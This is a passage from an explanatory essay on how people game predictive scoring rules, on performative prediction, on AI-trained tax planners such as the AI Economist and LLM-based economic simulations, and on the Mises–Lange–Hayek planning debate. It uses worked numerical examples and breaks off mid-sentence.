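Suppose a lender notices that people who make more calls repay more reliably, and gives applicants one point for each weekly call. Amina makes 12 calls a week and Brian makes 10. Once they know the rule, each can make m extra calls, which earn m points but cost time and money worth ½cm², where c measures how hard that person finds it. The net gain,

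$$m - \tfrac{1}{2}cm^2,$$

is greatest at m = 1/c. If c is 1 for Amina, she makes one extra call and scores 13. If c is 0.2 for Brian, perhaps because he has a cheap phone plan, he makes five and scores 15. The lender now ranks Brian first, although neither of them has become any more or less likely to repay.

If c were 1 for both, Amina would score 13 and Brian 11, so gaming would not change their ranking. The lender could subtract a point from everyone and predict as well as before, though both applicants would have wasted some effort. Gaming makes the predictions less accurate because some people can game the rule more easily than others. But those differences can improve prediction if the people a lender is looking for find gaming easier, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. If the two applicants'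 values of c were swapped, Amina would score 17 and Brian 11.

A lender who doesn't know how easily each person can make extra calls can still reduce the damage by giving fewer points per call. At β points a call, Amina makes 12 + β calls and Brian makes 10 + 5β, so Amina stays ahead as long as β is below 0.5. But with a smaller weight on calls, the lender also makes less use of whatever information they carry about repayment.

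Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, which chooses a rule for sorting people, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can spend money or effort to change the features the Jury sees. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant correctly according to the original features, so it has to choose a rule that anticipates the Contestant's best response.

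Finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast method can find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves, unless two classes of problem, P and PLS, are the same. As with mixed-integer programming, these results concern the hardest possible inputs. Hardt and colleagues found fast, nearly optimal methods for a natural class of costs, which includes those in the calls example. In practice, a lender's greater difficulty is that it doesn't know c.

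### Measuring the cost of gaming

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how people adapt to a scoring rule based on phone use. Working with the Busara Center in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they instead paid people weekly by mobile money, according to what the app predicted about them. The payments were about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, just under $5.

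In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two kinds of week to estimate c for each behaviour. The estimates, in cents, were about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. By the formula m = β/c, a reward of one cent would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were harder still.

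People also differed in how easily they could game the rule. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier on average, but this didn't explain most of the variation.

They then fitted two kinds of rule to predict each of eight targets, including income, marital status and performance on an intelligence test. The standard rules came from LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum of features and drops those that add little. LASSO assumes that behaviour will stay as it was in the unpaid weeks. The strategy-robust rules minimise the error at the behaviour people are expected to show once the rule is in force:

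$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\Big(x_{ik} + \frac{\beta_k}{c_{ik}}\Big)\Big)^2$$

Here yᵢ is the payment person i should get, x_ik is that person's natural level of behaviour k, β_k is the weight on that behaviour, and β_k/c_ik is the change in that behaviour the weight will cause, as in Amina and Brian's case. Because nobody knows each person's gaming ability when the rule is in use, the calculation averages over many draws from the estimated distribution of that ability. Both methods also included LASSO's penalty, and each rule could use at most three features so that people could read it on a small screen.

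These were the two rules for income, with weights in cents:

| Behaviour | Cost of gaming, c | Weight in standard rule | Weight in robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters. It still gives texts some weight because even an easily gamed behaviour carries some information.

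### How accurate the two kinds of rule were

From November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as having a particular trait, such as a high income. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of rule each participant faced and whether they could see it. People who could see the rule got the formula in words and a calculator with sliders. The others knew only the trait and the maximum reward.

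Participants who could not see the rule had little idea what to do. In 61 per cent of comparisons, their average behaviour moved in the direction that lowered their pay. When participants could see the rule, their average behaviour moved in the rewarded direction 75 per cent of the time, though few of the individual changes were statistically clear.

The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared difference between what people received and what they should have received), across all eight targets:

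| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if nobody changed behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, rule undisclosed | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rules would have been slightly less accurate than the standard rules if behaviour had stayed the same. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rules' error was 11 per cent lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Without disclosure, the difference was small and could easily be noise. Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 per cent, but if a lender had switched to robust rules when it disclosed them, its error would have risen by only 9 per cent. This matters for lenders who say they cannot explain their decisions because applicants would game the rules.

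People whom the researchers had already paid to change a behaviour might have been unusually good at gaming a rule that used it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) leave those people out in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, and the errors with disclosure barely change, at 4.68 and 4.11.

The choice of targets is a better reason for caution. The researchers preferred targets for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. Some targets were themselves measures of phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent in the first week, and texts are the easiest to game. For income, which is closer to what a lender would want to know, the errors with disclosure were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The income rule also gave people little incentive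 to game it. Given the estimated costs of changing their phone use, a typical participant would have found it worthwhile to raise a payment of more than $3 by only about 5 cents.

Phone use was also a very weak predictor of some traits. For above-median intelligence, where the right payment was either $10 or nothing, a standard rule had a predicted error of $4.97 even with no gaming, compared with about $5.00 for paying everyone $5. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how people respond to scoring rules than about whether phone use is a good way to judge people. A lender with years of repayment records would probably have a more accurate rule and more to lose from gaming.

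The cost estimates were useful but not very accurate. Björkegren and colleagues used them to predict an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the $4.64 they observed, but their prediction for the robust rules was close to the observed error ($4.02 against $4.13). They conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, so a lender may not need precise cost estimates. Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than running an experiment, but the guesses of 171 survey respondents had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

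Participants worked out their responses without help from today's language models. An AI assistant that told applicants what to change would make gaming easier, but its effect on accuracy would depend on who used it. If only Brian had one and it halved his cost to 0.1, he would score 20 and Amina 13. If both used one and had costs of 0.2, Brian would score 15 and Amina 17, restoring the lender's original ranking.

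### Stable rules and optimal rules

Companies more often deal with gaming by keeping a rule secret and periodically refitting it to the latest data. Whether this works is one of the main questions in research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data they are about. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction assumes that the data change smoothly as the rule changes, whereas strategic classification models what each person gains and loses.

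Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define the performative risk of a rule with settings θ as

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce when that rule is in force, and ℓ is the loss on one case z. An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. A stable rule θ_S meets a different condition:

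$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A stable rule is the best rule for the behaviour it causes, so a lender who collects new data while using it and fits the rule again will get the same rule. But refitting compares rules as if behaviour would stay the same, whereas finding an optimal rule requires accounting for how behaviour would change under a different rule.

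An invented case with one feature shows the gap between them. Say the number a lender wants to predict is equal to each applicant's natural phone use, which has a variance of 1. Gaming ability, 1/c, has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to natural use. If the rule gives weight β to phone use, people raise their use by β/c, and the mean squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + 2\beta^4$$

once the lender has corrected for the average rise. The first term is the loss from giving phone use too little weight. The second is noise from gaming, and it grows quickly because a larger weight both encourages gaming and passes more of it into the score. Giving everyone the same score would have an error of 1.

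The lender starts with data collected before anyone knew the rule, and a weight of 1 predicts perfectly on those data. Refitting the rule to data collected under a weight β then gives a new weight of 1/(1 + 2β²).

| Rule | Weight | Error on the data used to fit it | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Second fit | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Third fit | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
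| Fourth fit | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Stable rule, after many fits | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Optimal rule | 0.50 | – | **0.38** |

Refitting eventually settles at a weight of 0.59, where the lender's calculation matches what happens. The lender would then see no problem in the data, but a weight of 0.50 would do better. Even a lender who started at 0.50 would not stay there, because in the data collected under that weight, raising it to 0.67 would appear to cut the error from 0.38 to 0.33. When the lender makes the change, people game the rule more and the error rises to 0.51.

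Refitting may also never settle. If the variance of gaming ability is 6.25 instead of 2, the weight ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2, with errors of 2.60 and 0.65. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a stable rule if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the rule. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may not converge.

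Björkegren and colleagues found both problems in simulations. In one with three features, designed to make gaming matter a great deal, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. After a thousand rounds of refitting, the rule was still alternating between two bad versions, with errors of about 8,400 and 1,100, while the robust rule had an error of 6.9. In another simulation, which used the costs they had measured in Kenya, the refitted rule came close to the robust rule's accuracy after about four rounds and then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than if the lender had never refitted it.

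A stable rule can also be accurate because it causes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a lender predicts that an applicant will default, so it charges a very high interest rate that makes the loan impossible to repay. The prediction was correct, and the lender's records will never show that the applicant could have repaid at a lower rate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape events even when no efficient test can distinguish the predictions from the true outcomes. Checking predictions against outcomes is therefore not enough, and a lender could learn more by trying different rules on randomly chosen groups of applicants, as researchers did in the Kenya experiment.

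### When the change is a real improvement

The extra calls discussed so far are of no value to the lender. Other responses to a rule change what the rule is meant to predict. A student who studies for an exam gets a higher mark and also knows more, which is why teachers announce what an exam will cover. Björkegren and colleagues leave such responses out of their model, which is reasonable for texts because sending fewer of them doesn't raise anyone's income.

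If the rule counted savings instead of calls, Amina would go from 12 units to 13 and Brian from 10 to 15. If each added unit raises the chance of repayment as much as a unit of existing savings does, Brian has become the safer borrower and the lender is right to rank him first. If an added unit is worth half as much, their true scores are equal at 12.5 (12 + 0.5 × 1 for Amina and 10 + 0.5 × 5 for Brian). Both are then more likely to repay than before, but the rule overrates Brian by 2.5 and Amina by 0.5.

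People who save through mobile money in the hope of a larger loan may or may not become safer borrowers. Savings give a borrower something to fall back on, but someone could also borrow from a cousin for a week to make an account look healthy. A lender who treats all such saving as gaming and gives it less weight would discourage people from building up a real reserve.

How a rule should treat effort also depends on more than accuracy. If everybody games a rule equally, the lender loses nothing and may keep the rule, even though applicants are spending time and money gaming it. A government choosing the same rule would have reason to take that spending into account. It might also accept a less accurate rule if it encouraged people to save.

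To tell gaming from improvement, someone has to find out how changing the behaviour affects the outcome. Past records are not enough, because people who save may repay for other reasons, such as having a steady job. The weeks of random rewards in Nairobi measured how easily people could change how they used their phones. A lender could run the same kind of trial with savings, paying a random group of customers to save more and checking whether they repaid more of their loans than everyone else.

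## Setting taxes when taxpayers adapt

A lender can test a scoring rule on a random group of customers, but a government can rarely charge randomly chosen people different tax rates, so it usually has to predict how taxpayers will respond to rates that nobody has paid yet. In 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce tried to address this problem by building a small simulated economy in which the taxpayers and the government both learn by trial and error.

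### Equality against output

Governments can reduce inequality by taxing incomes and sharing out the money, but higher rates may discourage work. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of taxable income. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (2025) defines it as the percentage change in reported income for each 1 per cent change in the share of extra income that people keep. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in that share raises reported income by about 0.5 per cent.

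Take an invented economy with two workers who earn £30,000 and £10,000 when there is no tax. The government taxes all income at a single rate τ and splits the revenue equally. It wants to maximise total income multiplied by equality, where equality is 1 minus the gap between the two final incomes as a share of the total. With elasticity e and income in thousands of pounds, the score is

$$40(1-\tau)^e \times \left[1 - 0.5(1-\tau)\right]$$

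These are the results when e is 0.5:

| Tax rate | Total income | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| 20% | 35.8 | 0.60 | 21.5 |
| 33% | 32.7 | 0.67 | **21.8** |
| 60% | 25.3 | 0.80 | 20.2 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

The best rate is 33 per cent. It would be 60 per cent if the elasticity were 0.25, and zero if it were 1. A government that ignored how taxes change behaviour would expect total income to stay at 40 and would set the rate at 100 per cent, and nobody would work.

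Real tax systems charge different rates on different slices of income. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal rate at each income z:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}$$

G(z) is how much the government values an extra pound for people earning more than z, relative to the average for everyone. a(z) is large when many people earn about z compared with the number who earn more. A higher rate at z takes money from everyone earning more than z without changing how much of their next pound they keep, but it weakens the incentive for people near z to earn more. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, the best rate is 37.5 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 23 per cent with an elasticity of 1.

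Economists usually estimate the elasticity from past tax changes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the new policy. For example, few people move income from one year to the next while every pound is taxed at the same rate. More will do so once the rates differ, and the old elasticity will then be too low. This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, resembles Goodhart's remark about the money supply.

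### Training workers and a planner together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) introduced Salesforce's simulation, and a revised *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) tested it more thoroughly. In the standard version, four workers live on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. They collect wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes effort. A worker's utility is

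$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where C is the worker's coins, L is total effort, and η is 0.23, so each extra coin is worth slightly less than the one before. Suppose a worker with 100 coins can earn 10 more by building a house. Ignoring the cost of materials, the coins are worth 3.4 units of utility and the building takes 2.1 units of effort. If a tax takes half the coins, the rest are worth only 1.7, and the house is no longer worth building.

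The workers start by acting at random and learn by reinforcement, with their own utility as the reward, rather than being programmed to reason like this. The most skilled worker learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell them.

At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets in steps of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. It can see incomes, possessions and trades, but not skills. At the end of the year it collects the tax and shares it equally. The planner also learns by reinforcement, with social welfare as its reward.

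This two-level learning is unstable because the planner and the workers keep changing the problem the other has to solve. An untrained planner may tax away most of the income from building before the workers have learned to build well. The workers may then learn to do nothing, and with no income to tax, the planner cannot learn which rates are better.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this partly through a curriculum, starting with an easier version of the task. The workers first trained without taxes, while the penalty for effort rose gradually to its full level. The researchers then introduced taxes with a maximum rate of 10 per cent and raised the maximum step by step to 100 per cent.

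They also used entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for keeping choices varied. The entropy of a choice is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$$

where π_k is the probability of option k. A planner that picks equally among 21 rates has an entropy of 3.04. If it picks one rate 90 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is 0.62. A large entropy reward at first kept the taxes almost random, so the workers learned to respond to many different rates. The researchers then reduced the reward, and the planner began to favour rates that worked well. The second phase lasted a billion steps.

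### What the planner found

Zheng and colleagues first checked the method against a known answer. They used an economy where 100 workers choose their hours once and do not affect one another, as Saez's formula assumes. The planner's tax rates and the resulting welfare closely matched the formula's.

In the larger economy, the planner did better than the formula:

| Objective | Gain with 4 workers | Gain with 10 workers |
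|---|---|---|
| Equality × total income | 12% | 8.6% |
| Average utility, weighted towards low incomes | 8% | 2% |

The 2020 version reported a gain of 16 per cent on the first objective. It used an elasticity estimated from simulated incomes in the formula, whereas the 2021 version searched for the value that made the formula perform best. The fairer comparison in 2021 may explain part of the drop from 16 to 12 per cent. Compared with no taxes, the planner in the 2020 version raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered output by 11 per cent.

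The search also showed why the formula fell short. A standard regression put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With G at 0.4 and a at 2, the higher value would cut the tax rate from 26 to 9 per cent. Much of the gap between the two elasticities comes from trade, which the formula leaves out. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the skilled builder bought fewer materials and their price fell. The two least skilled workers then earned less, although they never reached that bracket. An inflated elasticity partly makes up for this omission.

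High earners also learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, which worked because the planner charged its highest rates on middle incomes. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on everything else. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 a year, or 128 in total. A worker who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 80. Under the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income, the workers did not do this.

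The planner's tax schedule gave workers a way to avoid tax, but it still outperformed the alternatives after they had used it. Unlike repeatedly refitting a scoring rule, the planner's training took the workers' responses into account, including any avoidance they had learned.

### A test with people

Zheng and colleagues also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, depending on their utility. The researchers shrank the income brackets of one fixed schedule from the AI experiments to a third of their size, because people earned less than the AI workers.

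In the first batch of games, this schedule scored about as high as the Saez formula and significantly higher than no taxes on equality times total income. In the second batch, it produced significantly higher weighted welfare than the Saez formula, the US schedule or no taxes.

This is encouraging for a schedule that the researchers had not retrained on people, but the game left out trade, the main reason to expect an advantage. Trade had made the formula fall short in the simulation, but the researchers removed it from the game because they could not make it easy enough to use. A tax year also lasted only thirty seconds, which left little time to discover tax avoidance. People did block one another from reaching wood and stone, a tactic that the AI workers had not used.

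The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because the players earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total. They attributed the low earnings mostly to connection problems and inactive players. But a tax that discourages work also lowers earnings, so this rule could have removed some of the games in which a tax system did worst.

### What the objective counts

Equality times total income sounds like a balanced objective, but it gives no direct weight to the richest person's income. If x₁ is the lowest of N incomes and x_N the highest, Zheng and colleagues' definitions multiply out to

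$$\text{equality} \times \text{total income} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2(N-i)}{N-1}\, x_i$$

With four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. An extra coin for the richest person therefore adds nothing to the score unless the planner taxes it and shares it out. Effort doesn't affect the score either, so a tax schedule that made everyone work twice as long for the same income would score the same.

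The weighted-utility objective does count effort, and it ranks the existing tax systems differently. The Saez formula always scored higher than the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times total income. With ten workers, the planner's own schedules also differed between the two objectives. So people who disagree about how much equality matters will disagree about the best schedule, even if they accept everything else in the simulation.

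### What the simulated taxpayers can do

Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to every new policy. That is true inside the simulation, but the researchers chose the workers' preferences, the burden of effort and the available actions, and real people may differ in all of these. The simulated workers could shift income between years but could not emigrate, hide income or hire an accountant. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because it depends on the welfare function and on which responses the simulation allows.

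The workers also know their exact tax rate, which many real taxpayers do not. *Tax Salience* (2026) considers people who notice only a fraction s of the rate, and shows that this multiplies their elasticity by

$$\frac{s(1-\tau)}{1-s\tau}$$

At a tax rate of 40 per cent, people who notice only half of the tax behave as if their elasticity were 0.19 instead of 0.5. In the two-worker economy, the same inattention would raise the highest-scoring rate from 33 to 100 per cent, because people would keep working even though the tax took all their pay. They would surely notice before long, but an optimiser with this objective could still score higher by making taxes harder to see.

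Later simulators are larger, though not necessarily more realistic. *TaxAI* (2023) trains a government as leader and households as followers, and Rawat reports that it can handle 10,000 households. Rawat also reports that a 2025 method by Mi and colleagues, tested in the same simulator, produced four times as much output per person as the Saez formula. No plausible change to income tax would quadruple a country's output, so the figure probably reflects the simulator, or how the formula was applied in it, more than the effects of taxes.

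*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months, using language models instead of a utility formula to play the taxpayers and another language model to set the taxes. Output was lowest when there were no taxes, whereas the AI Economist's workers always produced most without taxes. The two studies measure output differently, one by average wealth and the other by total income, but planners trained in the two simulations would still learn opposite lessons about whether redistribution raises or lowers output. The language model's taxes had the best combination of equality and output, but inflation, which was not part of the score, ran at about 8 per cent, higher than under the Saez formula.

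*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with invented biographies based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. A language model set the workers' taxes, and it did better when it gave them time to adapt. It reached 62 per cent of the best welfare the researchers had found when it changed the rates every 8 steps, and 90 per cent when it changed them every 128.

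In the main test, the planner's tax schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US federal rates. A simple search starting from that schedule raised the gain to 114 per cent. Karten and colleagues use this result as the Saez benchmark, so their planner fell short of the benchmark, although their abstract reports an improvement on Saez. The 93 per cent gain is also hard to interpret because it depends partly on whether workers judged the taxes acceptable. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction at about half of a worker's utility, so a worker who became satisfied would count as about twice as well off, even with the same income and hours.

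*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, warns that such simulations can reflect the language model's quirks instead of the population. It describes a simulation with 8.4 million agents that researchers checked against census and labour statistics for New York City. Matching present statistics is reassuring, but by Lucas's argument it does not test how people would respond to a new policy.

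Past reforms offer a better test. *S²-MAS* (2026), for example, simulates how 1,060 urban households would respond to China's 2018 tax reform, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. Researchers could compare such predictions with what similar households did, provided the language model's training data did not describe the outcome.

### Several optimisers and no single optimum

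If a single government sets taxes and each tax schedule leads to one predictable response from taxpayers, the best schedule is the one that results in the highest welfare. When several governments set taxes, each one's best schedule depends on what the others choose. Game theorists then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no government can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two countries each tax capital at 30 or 10 per cent. The first number in each cell is country A's welfare and the second is country B's:

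| | B taxes at 30% | B taxes at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **A taxes at 30%** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **A taxes at 10%** | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

There are two equilibria. If both countries charge 30 per cent, neither gains by cutting its rate, and if both charge 10 per cent, neither gains by raising it. Both prefer the first, but A should choose 30 per cent only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is more than two in three. Two learning systems that start with a lower estimate than this will probably settle on 10 per cent. If capital moved more easily, so that undercutting the other country was worth 7 instead of 5, both charging 30 per cent would no longer be an equilibrium.

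The two countries may also disagree about which outcome is best. When undercutting is worth 7, A would most like to charge 10 per cent while B charges 30, and B would most like the reverse. Choosing between these outcomes requires deciding how much each country's welfare counts, which neither country's objective function specifies.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated governments that compete for capital in this way. Training introduced the competition gradually, much as the AI Economist introduced taxes. In the same two-government economy, average household consumption was about 9,000 under one learning algorithm and 26,000 under another. With five governments, the paper's own algorithm produced the least inequality and the highest consumption, but also the lowest output. The algorithms may have found different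 equilibria, or some may not have reached one.

Researchers can check whether an outcome is an equilibrium by freezing everyone else's behaviour and retraining one participant to see how much it gains. A small gain suggests an equilibrium, although a weak learner could miss a profitable change. Rawat describes a study by Curry and colleagues that used this check on an economy of 100 workers, 10 firms and a government, and found several quite different approximate equilibria. The AI Economist's advantage held on average over ten runs with different random starts, but all ten used the same curriculum, which may have led them to similar outcomes.

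Letting taxpayers choose the planner adds another source of instability. When Karten and colleagues let three simulated workers vote, two of them kept electing each other, and the third's utility was about 25 per cent lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year and each new one reset the taxes, so welfare jumped under good tax schedules and drifted under bad ones.

The rules of a game also affect which outcomes its players reach. Rawat describes a climate simulation, RICE-N, in which regions negotiate emissions cuts. They either exchange offers in pairs or can join a club that sets a common minimum cut and charges tariffs on those outside it. The same simulated economy reached noticeably different temperatures and output under the two procedures, and the club held together without a central authority to enforce it.

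## Planning an economy with AI

A government that sets taxes still leaves firms and households to decide what to make, buy and charge. In a fully planned economy, a central authority would make most of those decisions. It would have to find out what people want and what every workplace can do, solve an enormous optimisation problem, and deal with managers who change what they report once the plan depends on it. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any authority could do this, and AI has revived the argument.

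### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Ludwig von Mises's essay *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* opened the debate. Mises accepted that people under socialism could still swap consumer goods, and that officials could learn the relative values of those goods from trades such as one cigar for five cigarettes. But the state would own every mine, machine and power station, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Officials could easily say whether they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, but they could not work out whether to generate electricity from a river or enlarge a coal mine. The two projects use different labour, materials and equipment over many years, and without prices there is no common unit for comparing their costs.

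In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that planners could set the missing prices themselves. Lange proposed a board that would announce prices, see what managers ordered, and raise the price of anything that ran short. Take an invented case in which two workshops share 100 kilos of tin. When a workshop already has t kilos, one more is worth £(120 − t) to the first workshop and £(90 − t) to the second. Each orders tin until another kilo would be worth less than it costs:

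| Announced price per kilo | First workshop orders | Second workshop orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| £60 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| £55 | 65 | 35 | **100** |

At £55, orders match supply, and no other split of the tin is worth more. A board that knew both formulas could calculate this price without trial and error. By 1967 Lange thought a computer could solve such equations in less than a second.

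Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that the data for this calculation are never "given" to a single mind. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another that a ship is about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is useful only for a short time. Prices let people act on it without sending it to anyone. If a mine floods and the supply of tin falls to 80 kilos, the price rises to £65 and the two workshops cut their orders to 55 and 25 kilos, without needing to know about the flood.

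Lange's board doesn't need to know the workshops' formulas either, so trial and error partly answers Hayek's objection. It works less well when goods vary and conditions change quickly. Hayek pointed out that official statistics lump together items that differ in quality or location. A buyer in a market can pay extra for purer tin, or for tin that is in the right town this afternoon, but the board would have to set a separate price for each variety and keep revising them all.

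### What computing power can solve

People use the term "knowledge problem" for two claims. The first is that a planner would have too many facts to collect and too many equations to solve. The second is that some knowledge cannot go into a database, either because it is tacit (people use it without being able to state it) or because it arises only when people trade. AI clearly helps with the first problem, but it is much less clear how far it helps with the second.

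The basic planning calculation is straightforward. Let A be a table showing how much of each industry's product goes into one unit of every other product, and let d be what households want. Total production x then has to satisfy

$$x = Ax + d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = (I - A)^{-1} d$$

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a power station burns half a unit of coal for each unit of electricity, and a mine uses 0.2 units of electricity for each unit of coal. To supply households with 90 units of electricity, the country has to generate 100, because mining the 50 units of coal uses up the other 10. Computers can do this for very large tables, and AI agents have solved much harder optimisation problems with hundreds of thousands of variables.

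*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper sympathetic to planning, reports that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. But it calls the knowledge objection "still very valid", because a planner would not know what to compute. In the example, someone has to find out the values 0.5, 0.2 and 90.

Simulations can hide this difficulty. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market, and the planner did better in every simulated world. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner, which has to estimate demand from noisy signals but is given the table A, while the market's firms do not use it. About 41 per cent of sectors in a typical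 world had no firm at all, and the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. The result therefore shows that the software works, but it is hardly evidence against Hayek. The AI Economist's planner faced a more realistic test because it could not see workers' skills, but it only had to set taxes.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both parts of Hayek's case. It turns local knowledge into data that people can store and send elsewhere, and increases how much data one decision-maker can process. Their model is about who should own the assets of a business, and they apply its lessons to industries and whole economies.

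In an example with two cafés and a head office, each café manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but nobody can write a contract that specifies this effort. Managers therefore put in only as much as their expected share of the proceeds makes worthwhile. A manager who owns the café gets a larger share because they could carry on alone.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds when the parties join in a random order. Half the time, a manager joins before head office and counts as working alone. One time in six, the manager joins when only head office is there, and one time in three, the manager joins last and adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés.

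The comparison depends on two numbers. Local autonomy, α, is how much a manager's extra effort is worth alone, as a share of its worth when the manager and head office run that one café together. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more the effort is worth when head office controls both cafés. Suppose the effort adds £60 when the manager and head office run one café, α is 0.2 and λ is 1.8. Leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward is:

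| Who owns the cafés | From working with head office | From working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers | 60 / 6 = £10 | 12 / 2 = £6 | £16 |
| Head office | 108 / 6 = £18 | £0 | **£18** |

Central ownership gives the manager more reason to make an effort whenever λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Here 1.8 is greater than 1.6. Head office also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more in total. Central ownership can sometimes produce more even when the condition fails. Any gain from coordination is enough if managers can achieve nothing alone, but λ has to exceed 4 if they do just as well alone.

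Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's argument. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which nobody else can hold. Owning the second café no longer helps head office when it works with only the first manager, so the £18 falls to £10. Head office then has the same incentives under either arrangement, and the managers should own the cafés however large λ is. If AI can record what the managers know and transfer it to head office, the £10 rises back to £18 and central ownership is better again.

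Head office may also be unable to process everything it receives. With N similar cafés and enough capacity for K of them, the condition becomes

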